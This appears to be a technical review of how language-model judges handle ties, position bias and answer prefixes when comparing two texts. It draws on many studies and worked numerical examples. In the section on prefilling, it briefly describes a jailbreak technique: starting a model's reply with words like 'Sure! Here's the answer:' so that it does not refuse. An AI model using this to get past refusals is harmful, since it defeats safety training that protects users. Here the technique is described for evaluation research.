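This result is strong evidence that language models can report ties even when the texts differ. But the task was unusually favourable to ties. The programs were simple, and the judges were prompted to consider only whether a program gave correct results, ignoring style, length and efficiency. A judge asked to choose the "better" essay has much more room to find a difference. The judges were also newer than the three in the checklist experiment, so we can't attribute the different results to the task alone.

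Even when the judge compared programs, an irrelevant addition to the prompt could reduce ties. In a follow-up with 32 of the items, the researchers showed the judge a third program that it wasn't allowed to choose. When the two candidates were equivalent, the third program was faulty. With the neutral prompt, Qwen3.8-flash-next's tie rate fell from 100% to 86%, while gpt-oss-120b still reported a tie every time.

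### Pairs that people called ties

A judge can be tested on ordinary answers by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) used data from Search Arena, an offshoot of Chatbot Arena where people compare answers from AI systems that search the web. In 5,103 comparisons with a single question, people declared a tie 20.5% of the time and called both answers bad another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25% of the questions.

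The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 declared a tie on about one in ten of the pairs where people hadn't picked a winner. When people had picked one, it chose the same answer about two thirds of the time. Part of the gap in tie rates may come from the prompt. Its instructions were to declare a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. The instructions didn't cover equally bad answers, whereas the human raters had a separate option for those.

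An earlier study, *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), found a similar gap for bad answers. People and GPT-4 compared answers in ten Indian languages, with a tie option for answers that were equally good or equally bad. GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the human annotators. When annotators had found made-up content in both answers, GPT-4 named a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. Naming a winner can be right in these cases, since one answer may contain less made-up content than the other. *PARIKSHA* also counted a three-way split among annotators as a tie, which raised the human tie rate.

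GPT-4 judged a sample of pairs in both orders, and its verdicts were consistent more than 90% of the time. So a judge can have little position bias and still pick a winner when people see a tie.

The question put to the judge matters too. Eight frontier models compared versions of a chatbot's answer that differed mainly in the placement of an advertisement. They answered six questions about each pair, including which version they preferred overall and which better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer. The prompt told them to choose a tie when they were uncertain or the difference was minor. These are the results for advertisements without a "sponsored" notice:

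| Judge | Ties, all six questions | Ties, overall preference | Ties, usefulness | Human ties it also called ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10.1% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.6% | 4.4% | 37.9% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 62.5% | 28.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 2.1% | 79.1% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 3.5% | 56.1% | 31.6% |
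| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 1.8% | 91.1% | 38.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.1% | 1.8% | 84.6% | 35.2% |

The published accuracy figures imply that human annotators declared ties on about 17% of the held-out judgments across the six questions. With a "sponsored" notice, the annotators declared ties about 20% of the time, compared with 3% to 17% for the model judges.

Without the notice, Claude, Gemini and Grok reported about as many ties as people did, but often on different items. Gemini's verdicts were the closest to the human ones, but it still missed more than 60% of the human ties. Each human verdict came from a single annotator, so even a good judge wouldn't match all of them.

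Most of the judges often declared ties on the usefulness question, where a tie is easy to defend because the rest of the answer was the same in both versions. On overall preference, none of them declared a tie more than 4.4% of the time. A judge's tie rate on one question is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

### When a low tie rate is justified

A judge may declare few ties because it detects differences that a coarser method misses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 declared a tie on only 3.9% of 7,000 pairs when it compared the answers directly. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs received equal scores, partly because it used only about 20 different scores.

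GPT-5 was 78.5% accurate overall on the 3,662 pairs where it gave both texts the same score but the reference scores differed. Its accuracy rose with the gap between the reference scores, from 66.3% for the closest scores to 94.1% for those furthest apart. For most of these pairs, naming a winner was better than declaring a tie.

The same data are still consistent with some tie avoidance. On about 520 other pairs, GPT-5 and the reference each gave the two answers equal scores. GPT-5 declared roughly 270 ties in its direct comparisons, of which about 77 fell on the 3,662 pairs with different reference scores. Even if all the remaining ties fell on the 520 pairs, GPT-5 named a winner on at least 60% of them. Some of those choices may have been correct, since two answers with the same reference score can still differ in quality.

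## Why a judge names a winner when the texts are equal

Researchers have measured tie avoidance much more often than they have explained it. There are five plausible explanations, and several may apply to the same judge:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Which is better?" presupposes a winner | Other questions about the same texts get more ties | Some support, but the experiments also changed other things |
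| Training data leave out ties | Judges trained on ties declare more of them | Conjecture for the judges discussed so far |
| The tie label starts with a low probability | Giving the tie option another label changes the tie rate | Conjecture |
| The judge has a separate threshold for declaring a tie | Instructions change the tie rate on equal and unequal pairs alike | The best supported |
| Different texts nearly always differ in something | Judges tie on duplicates but not on reworded texts | Good support, but it doesn't explain why a tiny difference decides the verdict |

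### The question, the training data and the label

Asking which text is better suggests that one of them is. Zarei and colleagues asked judges which of two summaries they preferred and offered "Equal" as an answer, but DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose it. When the researchers asked about informativeness, consistency, coherence and fluency separately, DeepSeek declared a tie in 46% of its verdicts when the article came first and 34% when the summaries came first, even though the researchers now told it to use ties "sparingly".

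So the model could declare ties between these summaries, but the overall question discouraged it. The wording may not be the reason, though. The new prompt also defined each criterion and replaced "Equal" with the digit 0. An overall tie is harder to justify, too, because a difference on any criterion can break it. If a judge declared a tie on each of four criteria 46% of the time, and those ties were independent, all four would tie only about 5% of the time.

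Asking a model to compare two texts may itself bring out differences in how it rates them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), language models assessed pairs of cover letters with the same content but opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. When the models rated each letter separately, the differences between the paired ratings clustered near zero. Direct comparisons generally gave more spread-out results, and the average result changed significantly from separate ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

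A judge may name a winner because of how it was trained. If developers discard ties before training a model on human preferences, the model never sees a pair for which "tie" is the right answer. Researchers do often discard ties when they evaluate models. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino kept 14,346 of 19,578 human comparisons from the WebGPT dataset, dropping the 27% in which both answers had the same score. But they used these comparisons as a test set, so this doesn't show what data any judge was trained on.

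The tie label could also be at a disadvantage before the judge considers the texts. If the logit of C starts 3 below those of A and B, C is about 20 times less likely than either unless the content of the texts closes the gap. This might contribute to the very low tie rate that Draxler and colleagues observed, since their prompt always used C for a tie. A tester could check by making A the tie option on some calls. The results on duplicates show that such a disadvantage, if it exists, doesn't always stop the judge from choosing a tie.

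Not all judges avoid ties. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared 12 models with human raters on pairs of arguments. The human raters declared ties in 14% to 18% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of quality. In some settings, a model declared ties in 63% to 74% of comparisons. Any explanation of tie avoidance therefore has to allow for judges that declare too many ties.

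### A threshold for declaring a tie

A judge might detect a difference between two texts and still have to decide whether it is large enough to matter. A simple model separates these steps. The judge forms a noisy estimate of the difference in quality and compares it with a threshold t:

```
estimate  =  true difference + noise

estimate above t      ->  first text wins
estimate below -t     ->  second text wins
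anything in between   ->  tie
```

Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens when only the threshold changes:

| Threshold | Equal texts: tie | True difference of 2: right winner | True difference of 2: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 93% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 69% | 31% |

The judge's ability to tell the texts apart is the same in both rows. With the low threshold, it names a winner for most equal pairs. With the high threshold, it names a winner for far fewer of them, but it also misses more real differences.

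Usami and colleagues saw this pattern when they gave Qwen2.5-32B the stricter prompt. Qwen2.5-14B detected every one-requirement difference but hardly ever declared a tie, so it seems to discriminate well and to have a very low threshold for naming a winner.

Other experiments changed the tie rate without changing the texts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five judges each made 1,000 comparisons under two prompting schemes that allowed them to select neither text. Every judge selected neither more often under the second scheme (82% to 94% of cases) than under the first (71% to 84%). Zarei and colleagues varied how much GPT-OSS-120b reasoned before answering. Its share of "Equal" verdicts fell from 12.7% at low effort to 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high. They ran each setting only once.

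More reasoning may have led to fewer ties because it lowered the threshold for naming a winner or because it uncovered more differences between the texts. Either explanation could also account for the finding in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* that larger models declared fewer ties. Tie rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they don't show whether the additional winners were right.

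*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) interprets a tie according to how the two answers differ. If they differ only in citation-like presentation, a tie means the judge has ignored an irrelevant feature, but if both reach the correct result and one supports it better, the judge has missed a real difference.

The threshold model is still too simple for some judges, because instructions evidently affect more than the threshold. Raising a threshold can turn wrong verdicts into ties, but it can't create new wrong verdicts. Yet Qwen3.6-35B made slightly more errors under the strict prompt, though this could be chance. Clearer evidence comes from Zarei and colleagues' tests, where allowing ties changed DeepSeek-V3.1's choices between the two summaries even though it almost never declared a tie.

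The remaining explanation is that different texts nearly always differ in something. Whether the judge then names a winner depends on its threshold. Exact duplicates have no differences, so even a judge with a very low threshold calls a tie. When a text has been reworded, the differences can be real, as GPT-5's direct comparisons in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* showed. But a judge with a low threshold can also name a winner because of a trivial difference or the order of the texts.

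### What a flip reveals about the judge's preference

A judge that flips when the texts swap places has given each text one win. This could be a hidden tie, meaning that the judge has no preference and picks a slot because it has to answer. The matches run by Draxler and colleagues seem to fit this explanation. The judge almost never answered C, but the two orders disagreed in 22.8% of matches, leaving no consistent winner.

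The quantities q and b, the judge's preference for a text and for the first slot, show what follows from a flip. At temperature 0 in a forced choice, the sign of the total decides the verdict. Suppose b is 2, and a positive total means that the first slot wins:

| Preference for X (q) | X first: q + b | Y first: -q + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Flip |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Flip |
| 3 | 5 | -1 | X wins twice |

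The judge gives identical verdicts in the first two rows, although it has a preference in only one of them. A flip therefore shows only that the slot affected the verdict more than any preference did. To identify a hidden tie, a tester needs evidence that q is at or near zero.

### Evidence that flips are hidden ties

Position matters more when the judge has less to go on. Labruna and colleagues tested this with 7,609 questions in Italian. In the easiest version, five models saw a passage containing the answer and chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The researchers then removed the passage. In the hardest version, both answers were irrelevant to the question, and the researchers arbitrarily counted one as correct. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed when the "correct" answer moved to the other slot:

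| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Two irrelevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 26.6 |
| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | 12.4 | 41.7 |

The effect of position grew at each step for every model. This was a question-answering test, but human raters behave comparably. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that human ties in Chatbot Arena are concentrated where two models are closely matched. The median tie rate was 21.1% when decisive votes split almost evenly. So model judges flip their verdicts in the kind of comparison that people often call a tie.

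Split verdicts also tend to follow a consistent rule, such as always choosing the first slot. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) collected four votes per pair, using two prompts in both orders. At temperature 0, a judge from the Qwen family split its votes evenly between the two texts on 929 pairs, and on 905 of those it chose the first slot all four times. If order had no effect, one prompt should have followed the first slot and the other the second just as often, but that happened on only 19 pairs.

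*Utility Engineering* (2025) goes further and argues that models have learned to express indifference this way. The researchers gave 23 language models forced choices between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times per order, and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that represents how much the model values it. In their model, utilities vary randomly around a mean:

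```
P(x preferred to y)  =  Φ( (m_x - m_y) / sqrt(s_x^2 + s_y^2) )
```

Here m is the mean utility of an outcome, s is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model always answers A, each outcome is chosen 50% of the time when the two orders are averaged. The formula then gives the two outcomes equal mean utilities, which is how it represents indifference.

For example, when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was lowered to $1,000, so position decided the answer only at $3,000. Across many models, utilities based on answers averaged over both orders also predicted other choices better than utilities based on a single order. The researchers call this "strong evidence" that order effects indicate neutrality.

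The evidence supports averaging better than it supports that interpretation. Averaging reduces the influence of position, so it should improve the predictions whether the underlying preference is zero or small. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers show that its preference was weak at $3,000, but they don't show that it valued the two outcomes equally.

Another objection is that a forced answer may express no preference at all. Someone who thinks a question makes no sense can still pick A when told to answer only A or B. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the additional answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "Depends" differs from indifference because the answer could change with more information, and a 50% average from forced choices would not show that difference.

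Labruna and colleagues saw something similar with the irrelevant answers. Although their prompt told the models to pick the more plausible answer even if neither was right, Llama, Phi-4 and both Gemini models gave unusable replies in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and order. When the passage was present, the rate was less than 1%. The researchers interpret the unusable replies as rejections of both answers.

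The objection doesn't make all forced answers meaningless. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models produced circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, which would be unlikely if the answers were arbitrary. But *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' survey answers became close to random after correction for order and label bias. Coherent answers on other pairs also don't show what a model prefers on the pairs where its answer flips.

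### Preferences that the order can reverse

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tested directly for preferences behind flips. They compared choices at temperature 0, where position can hide a weak preference completely, with choices at temperature 1, where randomness lets it show. Each pair appears equally often in both orders, and the share of choices that go to text a determines the category:

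| Category | Share for a at temperature 0 | Share for a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

Their worked example gives option a a value of 5 and option b a value of 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for coming first. At temperature 0, whichever option comes first wins, a by 5.2 to 5.1 and b by 5.3 to 5, so the judge appears indifferent. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the value of the first option, b wins 37.5% of the time when it comes second and 87.5% when it comes first. Its overall share is 62.5%, which reveals the preference for b.

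The researchers applied the test to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models chose between wall colours for a child's room and between job applicants' resumes. The options were in four tiers of quality, and the researchers selected close pairs. With the colours, every model chose the option in one position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0 in every tier.

In 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1, eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 resume pairs showed a statistically significant preference. Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0, it had chosen whichever colour came second, so it picked burgundy, the less preferred colour, when hot pink came first.

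This is why Yin and colleagues conclude that order can make models choose strictly inferior options. "Inferior" refers only to the model's own repeated choices, since there is no outside standard by which hot pink is better. Most of the preferences were small, often around 55% to 45%. Because 600 comparisons would usually miss a true preference of 52%, the test can't prove exact indifference, and some of the pairs without a significant result may also be fragile preferences.

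The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, which is another problem for the idea that a model has one fixed answer for "no preference". At temperature 1, the newer Claude 4 Sonnet chose the first colour 91% of the time in the best tier and 2% in the worst. By contrast, *Utility Engineering* found that a model's uncertain choices tended to favour the same letter throughout. The two results may describe different biases, because the colour prompt had no letters.

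High confidence doesn't show whether a judge prefers one text or is indifferent. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examined judges that compared search results by relevance. On about 75% of the pairs where the verdicts in the two orders contradicted each other, the judge's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. These judges were not close to evenly split between the two results, but a judge that always picks the first slot when it is indifferent would be just as confident.

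### Are flipped pairs more alike?

If flips are hidden ties, the texts in flipped pairs should be about as similar as the texts in pairs that a judge labels as ties. Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the summaries in each pair were in meaning, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. They also compared the summaries' structure using Smatch, which scores the overlap between graphs of who does what to whom.

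| Comparison | Similarity in meaning | Effect size (d) | Similarity in structure | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped pairs and consistent pairs | 0.876 and 0.868 | 0.11 | 0.375 and 0.371 | 0.04 |
| Pairs tied in both orders and pairs with a winner in both | 0.893 and 0.865 | 0.38 | 0.400 and 0.369 | 0.31 |

The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If similarity follows a normal distribution, a d of 0.11 means that a randomly chosen flipped pair is more alike than a randomly chosen consistent pair about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For pairs tied in both orders, a d of 0.38 corresponds to about 61%. Flipped pairs were the more similar group in only five of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

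So declared ties are somewhat related to how similar the summaries are, while flips are almost unrelated to it. This is evidence against treating all flips as hidden ties. Some still could be, because two summaries can be equally good even if they are very different, and one important fact can make one of two nearly identical summaries better.

The two rows aren't fully comparable, either. The flips come from a forced choice, and the ties come from a separate run that included "Equal" as an option. That run compared ties with pairs that had a winner in both orders, and some of those pairs were flips. The 404 ties came from only three judges because DeepSeek never declared a tie in both orders. The same summaries also appear several times in the data. The researchers therefore treat the pooled results as descriptive.

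Offering a tie option to a judge that flips is a more direct check, and the results differed between judges. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's flip rate fell from 27.1% to 12.8%, which suggests that many of its flips had been ties it couldn't declare. With the summaries first, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell only from 45.9% to 42.1%. The lack of a tie option can't explain its remaining flips, although it may still have had no real preference.

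The results for separate criteria suggest another cause of flips. Zarei and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write an analysis of each summary before comparing them, and allowed it to declare a tie. When the summaries came first, it flipped on 20.3% of pairs for informativeness, 0.2% for coherence and none for fluency. Judging informativeness means weighing one set of facts against another, so GPT-5-mini may have detected a difference between the summaries without being able to determine which was better. If so, it would be a mistake to record these flips as evidence that the summaries were equally good.

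## How an answer prefix changes the first token

Evaluators often add an answer prefix such as "I will choose Option" or "The answer is: (" so that the judge replies with a single letter. A one-letter verdict takes little compute to generate and is easy to read, but the prefix also restricts what the judge can write, which may change its position bias and how often it declares a tie.

### Why evaluators use prefixes

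Chat models often don't begin a reply with the answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that replies to multiple-choice questions may open with "Sure" or with a refusal, so the most likely letter at the first token can differ from the answer in the full text. An answer prefix supplies the opening words and leaves only the letter for the model to write. The evaluator then needs only one token per verdict and doesn't have to extract the answer from a long reply. The label probabilities also show how close the decision was, for example whether a judge that answers A gave it 55% or 95%.

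Prefixes were common before chat models, because a model like GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) had GPT-3 choose between two gambles, labelled F and J. They ended the prompt with "A: Option", where "A:" stood for "answer", and read the probability of F. This prefix is very close to "I will choose Option".

Researchers soon used the same method to compare texts. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used a prompt that showed two replies to a conversation, labelled (A) and (B), and ended with "The answer is:". It then used the probabilities of the two labels to train a model that scores replies. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used endings such as "Preferred Response=", read the probabilities of "1" and "2", and averaged them over both orders of the texts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) still uses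 a similar ending in a pairwise prompt, "Your response:". It tells the judge to answer only 1 or 2 and limits the answer to three tokens.

### A prefix in the prompt or in the reply

With GPT-3, the prefix was the end of the text. A chat model receives a conversation in which one marker ends the user's message and another opens the model's reply. If "I will choose Option" is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply after it. The prefix then only suggests a format, so the reply may begin with "C", but it may also begin with "Both" or "I".

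The evaluator has to put the answer prefix after the marker that opens the reply, so that the model continues it as if it had already generated those words. This is called prefilling. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) borrows the technique from attacks on safety training, which start the reply with words like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to keep the model from refusing. When the model is judging two texts, prefilling can also suppress a reasonable refusal, for example when neither text answers the question.

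Some models reason in a separate message before they reply. *System1-Arena* (2026), which tests quick decisions by language models, reads most open models' label probabilities at the start of the reply, without a prefix. For GPT-OSS, it reads them after the reasoning message. An answer prefix placed after that message would leave the reasoning intact.

### What the prefix rules out

If a judge has no separate reasoning step, the prefix "I will choose Option" makes it name a letter before it has written anything about the texts. It is unclear whether this increases position bias. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that Qwen3-4B was more robust to position bias and several other biases when its thinking mode was on, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judging without written reasoning reduced cases of extreme position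 bias, although it sometimes increased the average bias. Both results concern reasoning in general, not prefixes.

To keep both the reasoning and the prefix, Lee and colleagues first asked the model to explain which text was better, then added its explanation to the prompt, followed by the usual answer prefix. The drawback is that the explanation usually determines the answer. In *Constitutional AI*, label probabilities after written reasoning were close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

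The prefix also affects ties. "I will choose Option C" is ordinary English, but "I will choose Option tie" is not. The choice of tie label therefore matters more with some endings than with others:

| Ending | Tie labelled with a letter or number | Tie given as a word |
|---|---|---|
| I will choose Option | "C" fits | "tie" fits badly |
| The answer is: ( | "C" fits | "tie" is unusual |
| Preferred Response= | "3" fits | "tie" is possible |
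| My verdict is: | "C" fits | "tie" fits |

Suppose the texts are equally good and, without a prefix, the judge gives "tie" a logit 2 higher than that of A or B. The tie is then about seven times as likely as either letter. If the prefix "Option" lowers the logit of "tie" by 4 relative to A and B, because "tie" fits badly after it, each letter becomes about seven times as likely as the tie. Labelling the tie C avoids this grammatical penalty, but C may still be at a disadvantage because people probably write "Option A" and "Option B" more often than "Option C".

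A tie given as a word is also harder to measure, because the model can write "tie", "Tie", "equal" or "neither", and each has its own probability. An evaluator who measures only the probability of "tie" would undercount ties. *System1-Arena* handles a similar problem in yes-or-no questions by adding the probability of "Yes" to that of "yes", and the probability of "No" to that of "no".

Finally, a prefix can give more weight to how common each letter is in similar text. Binz and Schulz found a related effect in a different task, where GPT-3 tended to choose the option that appeared more often in the prompt. They suggest this came partly from its training, since a phrase such as "Option F" that has appeared once is likely to appear again soon.

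The letter A may have an additional advantage because it is also an English word. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave 26 small models questions that ended with "Answer:" and took the most likely of the four option letters as each model's answer. By this measure, 17 models chose A almost every time. Khatun and Brown suggest that A benefits from being a common word, but A was always the first option, so the cause could also be its position. For 17 models, the four letters together had a probability of practically zero, so the letter recorded as the answer was one the model was very unlikely to produce.

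A more specific prefix could reduce this advantage. After "Answer:", the letter A can begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C" (an example from Cappelletti and colleagues), whereas after "Option" it is almost certainly a label. But a specific prefix doesn't guarantee fairness, since Llama 2 strongly favoured B even though Papadatos and Freedman ended their prompt with an open parenthesis. They didn't run the prompt without the parenthesis, so the parenthesis's effect is unknown.

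### Separating content from bias

Log-odds make it possible to put a number on the effect of a prefix. The log-odds of A over B are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is the same as the difference between their logits:

```
log-odds of A over B  =  ln( p(A) / p(B) )  =  z_A - z_B
```

A positive value means A is more likely, and zero means A and B are equally likely. The earlier equations for preference and position bias also work in log-odds, with c, the effect of the content, replacing q. The first text is always labeled A, so b is the combined effect of slot and label. The log-odds are c + b when X is first and -c + b when Y is first.

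Suppose the judge's log-odds are 1.4 with X first and 0.2 with Y first:

```
b = (1.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.8
c = (1.4 - 0.2) / 2 = 0.6
```

Both readings are positive, so the judge answers A both times. That is a flip, even though the content favours X. If b were only 0.3, the same content would produce a consistent winner:

| c | b | X first: log-odds | Y first: log-odds | Chance of A over B, X first | Chance of A over B, Y first | Result |
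|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 80% | 55% | Flip |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 71% | 43% | X wins twice |

In a forced choice where the likelier letter wins, a flip occurs whenever b is larger than c in absolute value. A prefix can therefore cause a flip by increasing the bias or by weakening the effect of the content. If it left b at 0.3 but reduced c from 0.6 to 0.2, the readings would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge would again answer A twice.

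Treating the bias as a term added to the log-odds is a common simplification. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) corrects a judge by multiplying the odds of the first text by a constant, which is equivalent to adding a constant to its log-odds. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) also includes position bias as a single term in its model. But b can vary from pair to pair, so a tester should calculate it for each pair and look at the average and the spread.

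### Running the same pairs with and without the prefix

To measure the effect of a prefix, the tester has the model judge each pair four times, in both orders with the prefix and in both orders without it. Everything else stays the same, including the labels and the instruction to answer with one letter. Suppose the first row of the table above came from the prompt with the prefix and the second from the prompt without it. The prefix would then have raised b from 0.3 to 0.8 and left c unchanged. One pair proves little, but an average increase in b of 0.5 over several hundred pairs would be good evidence that the prefix increases the bias.

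If b changes, the tester can exchange the letters as well to find out whether the slot or the label is responsible.

To measure the effect on ties, the tester again needs pairs known to be equal. Comparing the raw probability of C can be misleading, because a prefix raises the probability of all the labels. These invented numbers are averages over both orders:

| Prompt | A | B | C (tie) | All three labels | C's share of the labels |
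|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without prefix | 15% | 12% | 3% | 30% | 10% |
| With prefix | 52% | 43% | 4% | 99% | 4% |

The probability of C rises from 3% to 4%, but its share of the label probability falls from 10% to 4%. The share also leaves out some ties. Without the prefix, 70% of the probability goes to other tokens, such as "Both", and some replies that start with these tokens would declare a tie. The tester should therefore also let the judge write full replies without the prefix and count the declared ties.

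The same problem affects b. If a judge rarely starts its answer with a letter, the log-odds of A over B at the first token may be a poor predictor of the verdict it would have written. The comparison is most reliable when the labels have most of the probability without the prefix. Otherwise, or when a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, the tester can compare flip rates and tie rates in the written verdicts.

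Reading the label probabilities after the judge has written its reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this with a judge that could answer "CONFLICTING" when the evidence didn't support one side. Across 279 replies, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000, because the reasoning had already settled it. In the 57 replies that showed the error under study, "CONFLICTING" wasn't among the 20 most likely tokens. A near-zero probability at that point doesn't show that a tie was never a candidate.

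### Tests of similar endings

No published study appears to have tested the exact wording "I will choose Option". The most thorough test of similar prefixes is by Cappelletti and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions rather than pairs of texts. They ran eight open models on 14 benchmarks, using the same prompts with and without "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " at the start of the reply. In both cases, they took the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer.

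Average accuracy rose for every model, by between 1.8 percentage points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). The researchers also checked how often the most likely token in the whole vocabulary was a valid letter. The table shows the results for MMLU, the exam questions, and Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations:

| Model | MMLU, no prefix | MMLU, prefix | Social IQa, no prefix | Social IQa, prefix |
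|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 90.9% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 95.3% |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8% | 89.9% | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1% | 55.3% | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 56.5% | 53.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 35.7% | 93.3% |

Without the prefix, the two Gemma models always opened with "The" instead of a letter. The prefix fixed this in most cases, but Phi-4 still failed to produce a letter on more than half of the MMLU questions, and on Social IQa the prefix made Ministral and Mistral-Nemo less likely to start with one.

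Accuracy also fell in a few cases. It fell most for Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, from 77.5% to 64.3%. On two benchmarks that need more reasoning, MathQA and the harder part of the ARC science exam, the prefix improved accuracy but often left it below what the models achieved when they could write a full answer.

The prefix's wording usually made little difference. The researchers tried ten prefixes, including "I choose: " and "My final answer is: ", and their average accuracy was generally close to the original prefix's. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the average was 66.9%, compared with 68.4% for the original prefix and 63.1% with no prefix. This suggests that "I will choose Option" would also make a letter more likely, though none of the ten prefixes ended with "Option".

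A clear instruction can sometimes have the same effect as a prefix. When Cappelletti and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to answer only with one of the options, its average accuracy rose by about 23 points, which was most of the gain they got with the prefix. The same instruction lowered Ministral's accuracy on most benchmarks. Villuri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to compare two texts and answer with exactly one character. Without a prefix, the model began its answer with a label in both orders of the texts on 99.8% of pairs. They mention prefilling as a plausible remedy for judges that don't begin with a label, but they didn't test it.

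Higher accuracy doesn't show that a prefix reduces position bias, and Cappelletti and colleagues didn't test order swaps or ties. For a judge that would otherwise begin with "The", a prefix may reduce b, because the letters then reflect a real answer. For a judge that already begins with a letter, a prefix is less useful and may prevent it from reasoning first. "I will choose Option" could therefore increase or reduce flips. It will probably reduce ties when the tie option is a word, because "tie" fits badly after "Option".

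### The space before the letter

An unnoticed space at the end of a prefix can also change the result. Most tokenizers have separate tokens for a letter alone and for a letter with a space before it, so "D" and " D" are different tokens with different probabilities. The natural next token after "Answer:" is " D", but if the prompt already includes the space, as in "Answer: ", the next token has to be "D".

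A 2025 paper on tokenization, *Mind the Gap*, compared these two versions on 15 open models. It is unrelated to the study of model preferences with the same title. On MMLU, all 15 were more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. The change was enough to reverse the top two places:

| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
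|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |

With an answer prefix, Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0% on one of five other datasets. The prefix also usually made confidence match accuracy better. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, the difference in accuracy with and without the prefix shrank to about half a percentage point and was no longer significant, probably because the reasoning had already determined the answer.

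For Llama 3.1 8B, the space affected accuracy more than shuffling the answer options did. Position bias could still matter as much or more, because a model can change many individual answers after a shuffle and still get about the same number right. The paper didn't measure how many answers changed.

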